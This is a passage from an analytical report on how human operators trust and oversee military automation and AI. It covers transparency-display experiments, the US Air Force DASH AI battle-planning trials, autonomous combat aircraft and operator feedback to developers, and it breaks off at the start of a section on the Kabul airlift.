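The displays in this line of work sorted much of the information for the operator. *Issues in Human‒Agent Communication* (Barnes, Lakhmani and colleagues, 2019) describes one in which the operator sets priorities, such as how much speed matters, and the agent then draws up plans to suit them. The screen compares plan A with plan B on each priority and shows the reasons and predicted outcomes. An operator who knows something the agent doesn't, perhaps that the enemy has just appeared near the east gate, can change the priorities and get new plans.

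The 2018 review also describes an experiment by Helldin and colleagues in which participants identified targets with the help of an automatic classifier. When the display showed how accurate the sensors were and how uncertain the result was, participants identified more targets correctly, but they took longer and found the work harder. The delay is probably acceptable for a planner, but it may not be for someone watching a ten-second countdown.

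The Autonomous Squad Member is a simulated robot that carries supplies for an infantry squad and finds its own way to a rally point. Its display uses icons that a soldier can read at a glance. In an experiment by Selkowitz and colleagues, each participant used four versions of the display, in varying order, while keeping track of the robot and watching a virtual landscape for threats. The plainest version showed level 1 information about the robot's surroundings, resources and goal. The second added the main reason for the robot's current plan, such as saving time. The third added predictions, such as when the robot would arrive and what it would use up on the way. The fullest version also showed how uncertain the information was.

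Participants who saw the robot's predictions were better at foreseeing what it would do and at explaining why it was doing what it did. The improvement in explanation is a little surprising, since the display with reasons but no predictions was meant to provide that. Perhaps people understand a robot's reasons more easily when they can also see the expected result. Showing the uncertainty brought no further benefit, and none of the displays changed the participants' workload. The effects were modest. According to the 2018 review, the choice of display explained roughly 6 per cent of the variation in comprehension and 10 per cent of the variation in trust. Participants trusted the robot most when they saw its predictions, which is desirable only if the robot was reliable enough to justify that trust.

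The convoy experiments are a reason to be cautious about simply showing operators more information. They used RoboLeader, an agent that acts as an intermediary between one operator and several robots. In earlier studies it had reduced the operator's workload and improved performance, but when it was highly autonomous, people grew complacent and accepted its mistakes. In *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017) tested whether showing people RoboLeader's reasons would help. Participants guided a convoy of robotic vehicles through a simulated landscape while doing several other tasks. Their screen showed a map, two message windows and four camera feeds. Some participants saw only RoboLeader's recommendation to change route, some also saw its reasons, and some saw the reasons with further detail.

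When participants had little other information about the route, the reasons made them less likely to accept a bad recommendation. Participants who also received the extra detail accepted more bad recommendations than those who saw only the reasons. Wright and colleagues attributed this to ambiguity in the added detail. If they are right, the amount of text matters less than whether an operator can tell what each line implies for the decision. An operator can tell what "IFF equipment has failed" implies, but may not be able to interpret a list of twelve sensor readings.

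Barnes and colleagues count the base defence, squad robot and convoy experiments as successes that reduced both misuse and disuse, which seems generous to the convoy study. They acknowledge a limitation of all three, that each trial was a separate decision. On a real watch, what an operator believes depends on what happened hours earlier. These experiments therefore cannot show how trust changes when equipment keeps failing and recovering, as it did on the Gettysburg.

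Barnes and colleagues also cite a finding they consider encouraging, from a study in which Wang and colleagues had people work with robots during a simulated reconnaissance mission. Participants trusted robots that were not always reliable if the robots explained their suggestions. This could equally be a warning, because the explanations may have helped people sort good advice from bad, but may also have made bad advice sound sensible. Trust ratings cannot be used to distinguish between these effects.

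The later work questions one of the model's starting assumptions, that information needs to flow only from the machine to the person. The 2018 review and Barnes and colleagues call for it to flow both ways. In their example, a ground robot on its way to watch a bridge falls behind schedule just as watching the bridge becomes urgent. The operator can give timeliness more weight and see what the agent now proposes, or suggest sending an unmanned aircraft and let the agent work out the consequences. Although the researchers do not use the term, this is double-loop learning, because they no longer assume that the operator need only be a well-informed observer. So far they have tested the new assumption much less than the old one.

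### Looking at the evidence first

All these displays present the machine's recommendation and then help the operator to judge it. In *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems*, Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh (2023) instead had participants make their own judgement before they saw the computer's recommendation, and then make a final decision. The participants, recruited online, played a commander in orbit around Mars who had to decide whether a probe should land. Some saw the positions of the satellites, the dust storms and the entry angle before they saw a proposed trajectory, and some of these also had to answer questions about that information, such as which satellite was closest. Others went straight to the trajectory.

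The computer was right every time in one phase of the experiment and 60 per cent of the time in the other, where it failed under a particular condition that nobody had told participants about. Participants who had seen the background first made better judgements before and after the computer's advice, and were better at working out where the computer went wrong. The Patriot crews lacked similar knowledge.

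The method also needs no access to the software's reasoning, which is useful when even its developers cannot explain it. It takes time, though, and participants had as much as they wanted. Each phase had 90 people across six combinations of displays, or only about 15 per combination, and participants didn't need any experience of the task. The result supports letting planners study a situation before they see the machine's answer, but not asking a battery's crew to do so while a missile is on its way.

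General knowledge of AI may also matter. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), by the political scientists Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, reports an experiment in which 9,000 adults in nine countries did an identification task in a national-security setting with advice from a person or an AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Automation bias appeared among those who knew a little and levelled off among those who knew the most. A short introductory course could therefore conceivably leave operators more prone to over-trusting AI than no course would. But Horowitz and Kahn could not randomly assign background knowledge, so other differences between respondents may explain part of the pattern, and the respondents were members of the public rather than trained operators.

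### Soldiers who preferred to drive

Most studies of people working with autonomous systems have taken place in laboratories and have limited relevance to the real world, according to a review of 76 studies cited in *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (Chen, Yoon and colleagues, 2025). If a simulated convoy takes the wrong road, nobody gets hurt, and volunteers who take part for only an hour have little reason to learn how a machine behaves.

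*Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles* (Brewer, Baker and colleagues, 2022) describes a 2020 study of twelve soldiers at Fort Carson, Colorado. Eight sat inside modified armoured vehicles and operated armed robotic vehicles or fired the robots' weapons. The other four ran the armoured vehicles. The soldiers trained in a simulator and then in the field before firing live ammunition at targets. Three of the four robotic-vehicle crews scored at least 600 of a possible 700 points. The least experienced crew, which was slow to find and hit its targets, scored 299.

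The crews shot well but did not trust the robotic vehicles. Drivers rated the vehicles' trustworthiness at 1.57 on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral, and gunners rated it at 3.5. Despite substantial training, the crews did many tasks by hand. Display faults had made it harder for them to see what was going on, and the vehicles could travel only slowly in autonomous mode. Brewer and colleagues also suspect that a lack of transparency when something broke made soldiers more wary.

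The problem here looks like disuse, whereas the laboratory studies focus mostly on misuse. It is hard to be sure, because the vehicles were early prototypes with technical problems, and a soldier who declines to rely on an unreliable vehicle has calibrated his trust correctly. To tell disuse from good judgement, Brewer and colleagues would have needed to know how often the autonomous functions would have worked if the soldiers had used them, which questionnaires from twelve people can't show.

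The gunners gave the vehicles' self-driving a low rating although they had never used it. Brewer and colleagues think the gunners may have picked up this opinion from the operators beside them. Laboratory experiments that test one person at a time will miss this kind of influence, but beliefs about the equipment and the target spread through whole teams on the Vincennes and in the Patriot units.

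### Battle plans in under a minute

In 2025 the US Air Force began the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), a series of experiments that uses AI for a different sort of decision. Software companies spend about two weeks with military operators, building tools that propose plans, such as which aircraft should strike which target with which weapon. Military planners call each proposal a "course of action", and commanders choose among them.

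At DASH 2 that summer, people produced three plans in about 16 minutes, and the software produced ten in roughly eight seconds. Major General Robert Claude, a member of the team that ran the trials, gave reporters those figures and added that the software's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) notes that the errors were subtle, which makes them harder to catch. Claude gave an example in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, saying the software might choose a weapon with an infrared sensor even though the sky was cloudy. Such a plan would look reasonable to anyone who did not check the weather.

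The official release on DASH 2, as Air University published it, was more positive. It reported that the software was as accurate as people, that one tool's recommendations were valid 70 per cent of the time, and that a single adjustment would have raised this to more than 90 per cent. Two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. That is around 300 per problem, or 100 a minute, which is more than any staff could read. If 70 per cent of 6,000 solutions were valid, 1,800 would be invalid.

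DASH 3 followed in Las Vegas in September 2025, with operators from the United States, Canada and Britain. Six companies and one military team brought tools. The Air Force's own article about DASH 3, on the military media service DVIDS, contains the figures that have since attracted the most attention.

| | Time to produce plans | Plans judged viable and tactically valid |
|---|---|---|
| People | about 19 minutes | 48% |
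| AI tools | under one minute | 97% for the best |

The machines' results come from Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team that led the experiment. He also said the tools were up to 90 per cent faster, but cutting 19 minutes to one saves about 95 per cent, so the two statements may refer to different tools or problems.

Ohlund acknowledged to Breaking Defense that the organisers had deliberately chosen problems outside the operators' normal training, such as protecting a drifting Navy ship or investigating a strange radio signal, and had put the operators under stress (*Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*, 2026). One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of documents beforehand, but the people, unlike the computers, forgot them under pressure.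 The Air Force used unclassified approximations of real data so that civilian companies could take part, which meant the operators were also working with unfamiliar figures.

The tool that reached 97 per cent also had help from its developers, who had cleaned up all the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into a form the software could use. The recorded time of one minute presumably excludes this work. In a real crisis, somebody would have to repeat it whenever the guidance changed, or the tool would have to run without it.

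The two percentages also aren't quite comparable, because the 97 per cent is for the best of several tools, while the 48 per cent is for the people as a whole. It would be fairer to compare the best tool with the best crew, or the average tool with the average crew. The difference is large enough that the best tool might well still outperform the best crew, but the published figures don't show by how much.

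DASH 3's simulation could not fully include weather, so organisers introduced effects such as closed airfields by hand. The only concrete mistake Claude had described from the previous trial was a failure to allow for cloud. A higher score in a test that largely left out weather is weak evidence that the developers had fixed this sort of mistake.

None of the tools was ready for use in operations, and generating courses of action is one of 13 steps the Air Force team identifies in producing a plan that people can carry out. The result is still impressive, because software that can produce mostly sound options in a minute would help a tired staff. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part, called some of its output "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation.

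### Could the operators find the bad plans?

Claude and Ohlund both expect a person to make the final decision, so a commander needs to know both the tool's score and how many of the invalid plans the operators would reject. The published accounts of DASH 3 do not give the second figure. Although the experiment has human–machine teaming in its name, they also give no score for the plans that people and software produced together.

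If operators accept every plan from a tool whose plans are 97 per cent valid, three bad plans in every 100 get through. Three also get through if the tool's plans are only 70 per cent valid but operators catch nine in ten of the 30 bad ones. Good software can therefore make up for inattentive operators, and alert operators can make up for poor software, so an experiment that measures only the software cannot predict how well the two will perform together.

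Operators would probably be less alert with the more reliable tool. In *From Reliability to Fit*, a US Army War College commentary, Pfaff (2026) takes up an argument by the philosopher John Zerilli and others that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable, because people stop checking it. About one in 33 of the more reliable tool's plans is bad. After a week of good plans, an operator may pay very little attention to the one that uses an infrared weapon under a cloudy sky.

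Another reason for doubt is that the people who would have to recognise the machine's invalid plans wrote valid plans themselves only 48 per cent of the time, on problems they had not trained for. Recognising a mistake can be easier than avoiding one, and some of theirs may have come from haste. But an operator who doesn't know what a jammer can do will not notice that the software has misused it. Checking also takes time. If a careful review lasts ten minutes, the team needs eleven minutes in total, which is still less than 19 but much more than one.

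Nguyen's trust in the tools grew as she used them, and the Air Force's article presents the same trend among other operators as progress. Under Chen's model, it would be progress only if the operators came to trust good plans more than bad ones. The organisers could have tested this easily by including some plans with known faults and counting how many of these the operators rejected, and how many sound plans they wrongly rejected.

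Pfaff would object that a plan is harder to evaluate than a label. An analyst can check later whether a vehicle was a tank, but a plan that fails may still have been the best one available, and one that succeeds may have rested on bad reasoning. He wants commanders to judge whether people and software together keep adapting to events, rather than ask how reliable the software is. He is right that it is hard to judge whether a plan was wise, but it is easier to check whether a plan is possible. An infrared sensor either can or cannot see through the cloud, so researchers can measure how well operators spot such errors.

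The Air Force continued the series in May 2026 with MASH, a larger experiment that combined several of the tools (Henley, 2026, *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*). This time the operators' job included stress-testing the software's logic and reporting its limits to developers who sat behind them. One captain said that his team could do five or six tasks in the time that one had taken a week earlier, and the organisers reported more and better plans in the second week. Stress-testing gives operators practice in the skill that matters, but unlike somebody using the finished tool on a busy night, they know that there are faults to find. Henley does not report how many faults they found or missed.

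Between DASH 2 and MASH, the companies corrected their software and the Air Force improved the way the tools fit together. This is single-loop learning, in this report's terms rather than the Air Force's. It leaves in place the assumption that a human in the loop will stop whatever the software gets wrong. Patriot's testers assumed the same about their operators and never checked. Another DASH experiment in July 2026 measured how operators carried out each step of their work, but Henley's later account, *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, again gives no accuracy figures. Ohlund plans to give operators more ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. Such problems are closer to war, but they will also make it harder to say which plans an alert operator should have rejected.

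## Autonomous combat aircraft: when the right action is a surprise

An officer who finds something odd in a computer's battle plan can check it before any aircraft takes off. The US Air Force is now buying combat aircraft whose software makes choices in flight, when there is much less time to check. *A Rulebook for Surprises* (Search, 2026) argues that the people supervising these aircraft should expect odd behaviour and sometimes let it continue. Major Greg Search is a test pilot and the first Air Force pilot to operate one of the new aircraft. Aircrews have traditionally treated surprising behaviour by a machine as a malfunction, and Search thinks that if they keep doing so, they will lose much of the benefit the new software is meant to provide.

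### A fleet without crews

The Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) programme is developing uncrewed jets to fly beside fighters such as the F-35. The uncrewed jets extend the fighters' sensors and weapons and take risks that would otherwise fall to pilots. General Atomics builds the FQ-42A Vengeance and Anduril builds the FQ-44A Fury. According to Military Times' *US Air Force awards first CCA production contracts to General Atomics, Anduril* (2026), the Air Force ordered production of both in June 2026 and expects to buy more than 150 by the end of the decade. In September it announced a goal of 500 by 2032.

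The Air Force is buying the software separately from the aircraft. It owns a common standard, the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture, which lets it move software from one type of aircraft to another and change suppliers. Anduril, RTX Collins Aerospace and Shield AI are competing to write the software, and the Air Force plans to name one main supplier by summer 2027. Until then, operators could have to learn six combinations of three companies' software and two types of aircraft.

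The Fury fired an air-to-air missile at a digital target over the Mojave Desert in July 2026, and the Vengeance did the same in November, as DefenseScoop's *Air Force touts successful CCA live-fire test with General Atomics* (2026) reported. In the July test, Anduril's software received the target data and then a human operator authorised the shot, according to Primary Ignition's *Air Force CCA Program Gets Names, Targets 500 Aircraft by 2032* (2026), an investors' article drawing on the trade press. The Air Force says that only a human operator can release a weapon.

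Shield AI claims two further firsts, according to Defense Daily's *Hivemind Enabled Drone Teaming for USAF CCA Last Month, Shield AI Says*. It says its software carried out directives from a pilot flying an F-22, and flew several CCAs in formation while they practised tactics against distant aircraft. The company did not say how many aircraft flew in the formation.

The Air Force asked for $2.37 billion for the programme for 2027, including its first money to buy these aircraft, but MeriTalk's *Air Force Plans to Field 1,000 Autonomous Aircraft by 2032* reported in September that Congress had not yet approved the request and was funding the government under a temporary measure until 11 December. Both aircraft were due to fly that month in an exercise called Emerald Flag. The Air Force would not tell DefenseScoop what it hoped to learn from the exercise and promised only "limited details"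 afterwards, so outsiders may never find out what surprised the operators.

### Written rules and learned policies

An autopilot follows rules that engineers wrote. One rule might be to turn left whenever the aircraft comes within five miles of a boundary. Anyone who knows the rule and the aircraft's position can predict the turn.

Engineers who train an agent specify what counts as success and leave the software to find a way of achieving it. In reinforcement learning, a common method for air combat, the software tries actions in a simulator, receives a numerical reward for the results, and adjusts itself to collect more. This produces a policy, a mathematical function that takes in what the aircraft senses and puts out an action. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected value of

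r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …,

where r₁ is the reward at the first step, r₂ the reward at the second, and so on, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for a little less.

Suppose an agent earns one point for every second it stays inside an area and loses 1,000 points for leaving. As it approaches the northern edge, a left turn and a right turn earn the same reward, so the direction it turns will depend on details of the training that no operator has seen. The engineers could add a small penalty for right turns, but only if they realise beforehand that the direction matters.

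This doesn't make the agent random. Search points out that a trained model produces its actions from the data it receives, so testers can measure its tendencies. An operator may be able to learn, for example, that it turns left nine times in ten without learning why.

Written software can surprise people too. On 6 April 2026 a Vengeance prototype crashed shortly after take-off. Ryan's *YFQ-42A Back In Flight Test Program* reports that General Atomics traced the accident to the autopilot's calculations about the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity, changed the software and resumed flying. In Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*, the company's president said the fault lay in a new high-performance autopilot designed for the prototype. As far as General Atomics has described it, the repair is single-loop learning, because it corrects a calculation.

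The crash complicates Search's advice to judge surprises on their merits. A sudden turn could come from an agent that has found a better route or from an autopilot that has miscalculated, and the two might look identical to the operator. Surprising behaviour from the autopilot is almost certainly a fault, so the operator would first have to know which software had produced the turn.

### A turn the pilot did not want

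In autumn 2025, Search stood by to fly the aircraft himself if the agent had to be overridden. He says a single keystroke changed his job from pilot to something like a dog handler.

In its first live-flight task, the agent had to hold an altitude and a speed inside a defined area on the map and decide for itself which way to turn to stay there. This would be easy for a human pilot or an autopilot with a written rule, but the agent made what Search calls an inappropriate turn. He took over and commanded a heading that the team had planned in advance, because another turn in an unexpected direction might have led to a mid-air collision. The team also had an expert on call throughout.

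To intervene well, Search needed to know which turns would be acceptable and what other aircraft were nearby, and to have a safe command ready before anything went wrong. The planned heading gave him a command he could use without first working out why the agent had turned. That was sensible because two aircraft flying straight at each other at 480 knots each close at 16 nautical miles a minute, which leaves the operator 15 seconds if they are four miles apart.

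The incident gives little support to the argument Search builds on it. The only surprise he describes from a real flight was a bad one, and he dealt with it in the traditional way, by stopping the machine and making it do something predictable. He gives no example of an agent that did something unexpected in the air and turned out to be right, so his case for good surprises is a forecast. It may well be correct, because software that searches for solutions will presumably find some that people overlook, but an operator can't judge from one unwanted turn in a simple test how often to expect good surprises. He also doesn't explain what made the agent turn or what the developers changed afterwards.

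### What an agent manual would contain

Air Combat Command, which prepares the Air Force's fighter units, has drafted three volumes of CCA flying manuals. Search has reviewed them and says existing guidance still does not teach operators to tell whether an agent that surprises them is "smart or broken". He wants a separate "agent manual" for any aircraft using the shared software. The Air Force already has similar manuals for flight testing and for evacuating patients by air, each covering one mission across many types of aircraft.

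He rejects three simpler solutions. Senior leaders could tell units how to use the aircraft, but he thinks the people who fight should decide what is valuable. The aircraft manuals could tell operators to expect the unexpected, but that is too vague to help. The Pentagon could also amend Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, but he thinks such detail doesn't belong in a document at that level.

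The manual would grade tasks by how hard they are for the agent, which may have little to do with how hard they are for a person. A pilot who has spent 20 years supporting ground troops in an F-16 might struggle to switch to the B-2 bomber's stealth mission. According to Search, an agent trained to support troops inside a rectangular area might adapt more easily to a strike mission than to supporting troops inside an area of another shape.

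A simple example shows why the shape of the patrol area could matter so much. Suppose the area is a square 40 nautical miles on each side. An aircraft is 25 miles east and 38 miles north of the south-west corner, and is heading straight for a point 38 miles east and 25 miles north. Then headquarters closes a ten-mile square in the north-east corner. The whole route was permitted before, but about four miles of it now cross closed airspace. A straight line between two points in a rectangle always stays inside it, but in the new L-shaped area it may not. An agent that has only flown in rectangles could have learned to take straight lines, which would always have kept it in permitted airspace until the closure. Search uses a similar case, in which an agent cuts a corner to cover more ground.

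Before a mission, operators would therefore compare the inputs they expect that day with the conditions the agent trained on. A new area shape or poor sensor data would be a warning. Operators would again be checking the operating envelope, but a learned policy's limits can be hard to see because they depend on which examples the training included.

Search also wants the manual to replace gut feeling with probabilities. Simulators would show operators how reliably the agent performs each task under various conditions. He admits that producing these figures will be difficult, and that an agent with ten thousand years of perfect training data would still make mistakes if the latest update contained a bug.

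Even a good probability would not tell the operator what to do, because that also depends on the stakes. Let p be the chance that a surprising action is a mistake, H the harm if the operator lets a mistake continue, and B the benefit lost if the operator stops a good action. Stopping it makes sense when p × H is greater than (1 − p) × B, which is the same as

p > B ÷ (B + H).

The figures below are invented.

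| Surprising action | Harm compared with benefit | Stop it if the chance of a mistake is above |
|---|---|---|
| An odd patrol route through empty airspace | equal | 50% |
| An odd turn near a friendly aircraft | 99 times greater | 1% |
| An odd choice of where to send a missile | 999 times greater | 0.1% |

An operator can take time to look into the patrol route but should stop the turn near a friendly aircraft unless the agent is almost certainly right. Showing that an agent is reliable enough for the last row would take a lot of testing. As a rule of thumb, if testers see no mistakes in n independent trials, they can be about 95 per cent confident that the true error rate is below 3 ÷ n. To show that it is below one in 1,000, they would need 3,000 trials without a mistake. A simulator can run that many overnight, but a flight test team can't, so the figures in the manual will mostly describe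 how the agent performs in simulation.

The last element of the manual is the operator's spare attention. People often ask Search how many of these aircraft one person can fly. His answer is one if the person is landing it with a joystick, and potentially hundreds if the aircraft are patrolling fixed areas. A fighter pilot racing to intercept an enemy might manage one command every five minutes. At 480 knots a CCA covers 40 miles in that time, the full width of the square in the example. The manual would therefore rate a task as harder when the agent is likely to need more commands than the operator can give. This seems to be the most useful part of the proposal because it treats a shortage of attention as something to plan around, whereas the Patriot crews' superiors had expected them to stay alert.

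Frequent updates could undo much of this work. Shield AI hopes that the Air Force will eventually fly a sortie, update the software overnight and fly again the next day, according to UA.News' *US Air Force semi-autonomous drones fly in formation for the first time*. Developers could then correct an unwanted turn within hours, but the update could also make the previous day's reliability figures wrong, along with whatever the operators had learned from watching. The simulator could rerun its trials before morning, but the operators would need time to relearn the agent. A single manual shared across the fleet would at least be easier to revise than a separate one for each aircraft, which is one reason Search wants one.

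Search's proposal would qualify as double-loop learning (he does not use the term) because it drops the assumption that unexpected behaviour is a fault until somebody proves otherwise. So far it is one officer's proposal, and he stresses that the views are his own.

### Building trust through dogfights

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) had already been trying to get pilots to trust such agents. Its Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme used the dogfight, a close-range fight between aircraft, as its test problem. According to *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021), ACE started there because pilots must master the basic manoeuvres of close combat before they move on to harder missions, such as escorting other aircraft.

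DARPA tested the idea in simulation with the AlphaDogfight Trials, a series of knockout tournaments between eight finalists. Some teams wrote rules for their agents, and others relied entirely on machine learning. The agents practised against one another, against expert fighter pilots, and against opponents that DARPA supplied, one of which behaved like a cruise missile. The 2021 paper describes how one team tuned its agent's rewards in detail for dogfighting.

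ACE's developers then put an agent into the X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16. According to *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning* (2024), the agent controlled the aircraft on several sorties against various simulated opponents and weapons. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that one team trained a new type of neural network and had it flying the real aircraft within six months.

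That paper, by an Air Force test pilot, also describes how narrow the achievement was. The X-62A did not use real-world sensors or face a contested environment or an uncooperative opponent, and it flew only air-to-air missions. The teams worked with a fixed set of inputs, permitted actions and tasks. Those flights would have given a pilot good grounds to trust the agent in a dogfight with perfect information, but hardly any to trust it on a patrol with a jammed sensor. Under Search's manual, most combat missions would fall outside what that agent had trained on. In its next programme, AIR, DARPA plans to use several agents at once and give them incomplete information and changing conditions, which is closer to what a CCA will meet.

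ACE's stated aim was to "increase trust in combat autonomy", which is not quite the same as calibrating it. Winning is easy to score, but a pilot can watch an agent win ten fights and still be unable to predict what it will do in the next one. Testing whether pilots' trust was calibrated would require comparing the moments when they took over, or wanted to, with the moments when the agent was going wrong.

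Ordinary flight records can supply some of this evidence. *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft* (2025) describes a Canadian project that fitted autonomous flight software to a two-seat light aeroplane. The software could take the aircraft from one airport gate to another, and a safety pilot aboard or a remote pilot at a ground station could take over manually. The researchers flew these tests to develop and demonstrate the software, and later used the data to trace how people's trust changed. A takeover is better evidence of trust than a questionnaire answer because it shows what someone did when it mattered. The same method would suit the CCA flights, and Search's override would count as one well-judged takeover.

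### Surprising routes and surprising effects

Search thinks an air force unwilling to give agents some latitude should buy remote-controlled drones or missiles instead. People who worry about the responsible use of force start from a weapon's effects. Article 36, for example, wants a commander to know what a weapon could hit. The Lieber Institute's *Clarity and Consequence* (2025) adds that the law of armed conflict presumes commanders and pilots have some room to decide, and that designers of aircraft like the Fury hope to give the human pilot a few more seconds of clarity before a strike. A pilot who spends those seconds wondering what the agent is doing would lose that benefit.

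The two positions conflict less than they first appear to, because Search wants freedom in how the aircraft flies, while his critics would mostly want to foresee whom it might harm. The tasks he expects the agent to do don't include selecting targets or using weapons. If a CCA is limited to a certain area and task and can't fire without a person's approval, its operator can be surprised by its route and still know roughly what harm it could do to anyone. These limits reduce the harm H in the calculation above, which makes it reasonable to tolerate more surprises.

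How well this works depends on what enforces the limits. On the first live flight, the agent's task was to work out for itself how to stay inside an area. If the learned policy also enforces the aircraft's boundary, the boundary is only as predictable as the policy. A commander would have much better reason to rely on the boundary if separate software with written rules overrode the agent to keep the aircraft inside. Such software can also fail, as the April crash shows, but engineers can at least check its rules line by line.

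An area limit also does little to protect anyone else inside the area. Search worried about a mid-air collision, and a CCA can hit a friendly fighter without leaving its permitted airspace. Either the area has to be empty or the aircraft needs a separate rule about keeping its distance. An empty area is hard to arrange for a CCA because its main job is to fly beside a piloted jet.

Human approval of weapons is the most important of the limits, but people can approve a shot because they are wrong about the target, as they did on the Vincennes and in one of the Patriot shootdowns. A CCA extends the pilot's sensors, so the pilot who approves a shot may be relying on what the CCA detected. *Ready, Fire, Aim*, an article by Browne, Harp and colleagues in an Air Force journal, names perception, data and vulnerability to an adversary as fundamental problems that undermine the feasibility of autonomous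 combat aircraft. If the article is right about perception, the pilot's approval can be no more reliable than the information on the screen, which the agent helped produce.

Another reason not to assume that a surprising action is a good one is that an enemy who learns how to mislead the agent could deliberately make it behave strangely. An operator who has learned that strange behaviour is often clever might then not intervene in time. Search's manual could allow for this by treating any sign of jamming or deception as a departure from the training conditions, but his article mentions the enemy mainly as a cause of delays and noise in communications.

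Losing contact is the hardest case. When a traditional uncrewed aircraft loses its link to the pilot, it follows a fixed set of pre-approved actions, perhaps flying home at a set height, so operators know beforehand what it will do. An agent with more freedom could do something better, such as avoiding a storm on the way, but nobody could correct it if it did something worse. The case for written rules is therefore strongest when the link is down, but the advantages of an agent with more freedom may also be greatest then, and enemy jamming may make lost links common. Limits on area, task and weapons reduce the consequences of a wrong choice but don't remove this conflict.

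### Teammate, tool or dog

The Air Force calls the aircraft "collaborative" and others call them loyal wingmen, terms that suggest a teammate. Search wants a culture of collaborating with agents to replace one of controlling them, but his own examples suggest that a CCA makes a poor colleague. He writes that a leader can appeal to what a reasonable person would assume, or to what everyone learned at flying school, when dealing with a human wingman. Neither works with an agent, so he thinks a manual about agents should deal with supervising systems rather than leading people.

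The word "tool" misleads operators in a different way, because people expect a tool to do only what they tell it. Calling a system a tool doesn't guarantee close human control either. Barrett (2026), in *‘It’s not science fiction’*, reports that Michael Hiatt, chief technology officer of the defence company Epirus, regards AI in counter-drone defence as a tool. Yet Hiatt wants people to be in the loop only at first, and eventually to start the process and then step out of the loop. That gives the machine more freedom than Search's teammate would have, at least over weapons. Nichols (2026), in *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, prefers the language of command, which emphasises the duties of the person in charge.

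Who commands the aircraft may matter more than what people call it. *Cockpit or Command Center?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, examines whether CCAs should take orders only from a pilot in a nearby cockpit or from a distant command centre. A pilot flying alongside can see an odd turn but has little attention to spare, while someone in a command centre may have more attention but depends entirely on the link. The two would need different displays and training, and one might be able to judge a surprise that the other could not.

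Search's dog handler is probably the best of these comparisons, and it fits the National Academies' point that a search dog can be part of a team without searching as a person would. A handler expects the dog to notice things that people miss, doesn't mistake it for a person, and keeps it on a lead near traffic. But a handler also works with the same dog for years and learns its habits, whereas the CCA's operators may get a new agent from a new supplier in 2027, and Shield AI would like to give them a slightly different one every morning.

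## Feedback from operators to developers: the Kabul airlift and Ukraine's drones

Shield AI hopes to be able to change an aircraft's software overnight. An operator who reports an odd turn on Monday could then fly a corrected version on Tuesday. Users of most military software have had to wait far longer for corrections. Jeffrey Ding argues in *Machine Failing* (2024) that this delay helps cause accidents, because developers learn what users know only after settling the design.

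### Accidents that begin in development

Military software projects typically follow the waterfall model. Officials write the requirements, a contractor designs and builds the software, testers try it, and the forces then receive it. Operators have little say before the tests. Ding cites a study of military aviation mishaps that traced 70 to 90 per cent of the decisions that matter for safety to the first stage, when engineers choose the basic concept.

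Developers who seldom meet users tend to build confusing controls. John Hawley, the psychologist who studied Patriot, recalls an early interface so sensitive that an insect landing on it could change the settings. The Army fielded it anyway because it had already spent the money. Such hazards are usually slow and expensive to correct by the time operators can point them out.

Developers may also misjudge how people will use a system. In 1991 a Patriot battery failed to stop a Scud that hit an American barracks at Dhahran, in Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. The battery's computer had been running so long that a timing error had made its tracking imprecise. Specialists had written a correction but gave it low priority because they doubted that crews would run the computer that long without restarting it, an assumption they might have corrected by talking to a crew.

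Ding responds to two older theories. Supporters of normal accidents theory think accidents are inevitable in complex systems that are also tightly coupled, meaning that one failure quickly sets off the next. Tight coupling calls for a central authority that can act immediately, but in a complex system only the people close to a problem understand it. In Ding's example from 1979, American warning computers reported a major Soviet attack after training data entered the system just as a circuit briefly failed.

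Researchers who study high reliability organisations are more hopeful. They think an organisation can prevent such accidents if it defers to experienced operators, learns from its failures and moves authority up or down depending on the situation. The US Navy's nuclear submarines and aircraft carriers are among their best examples.

Ding objects that people who apply either theory to military software examine a system only once it is in service, and so overlook the contractors. Official investigators often do the same. In the report on the USS Vincennes, Ding counted more than 70 references to the captain and none to RCA, the company that built Aegis.

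Each of the three theories helps explain the 2017 collision of the destroyer USS John S. McCain with an oil tanker near Singapore, which killed ten sailors. The strait was crowded and the navigation system complicated, as normal accidents theory would predict. The crew were exhausted and poorly trained, which a high reliability organisation would have avoided. The designers had also replaced mechanical throttles with touch screens without consulting the Navy's own experts on human factors. Operators regularly switched off the touch screen to avoid moving the rudder by accident. When the Navy surveyed its crews after the collision, they overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls, which the designers could have learned by asking them earlier.

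The McCain collision is also a reason to doubt high reliability researchers' trust in experienced people who work around the rules. The ship's captain didn't understand some of the automatic functions and was used to running the system in backup mode, which removed built-in safeguards.

Ding's cases are strong evidence that late feedback contributed to these accidents. They are weaker evidence that it makes accidents more likely, because the waterfall model was the normal way to develop military software and must also have been used for many systems that never had a serious accident. Ding doesn't claim that his theory replaces the other two. Late feedback can be the reason a system is so complex, or the reason its crew cannot manage it. He then turns to a success to show what early feedback achieves.

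### A blank screen during the Kabul airlift

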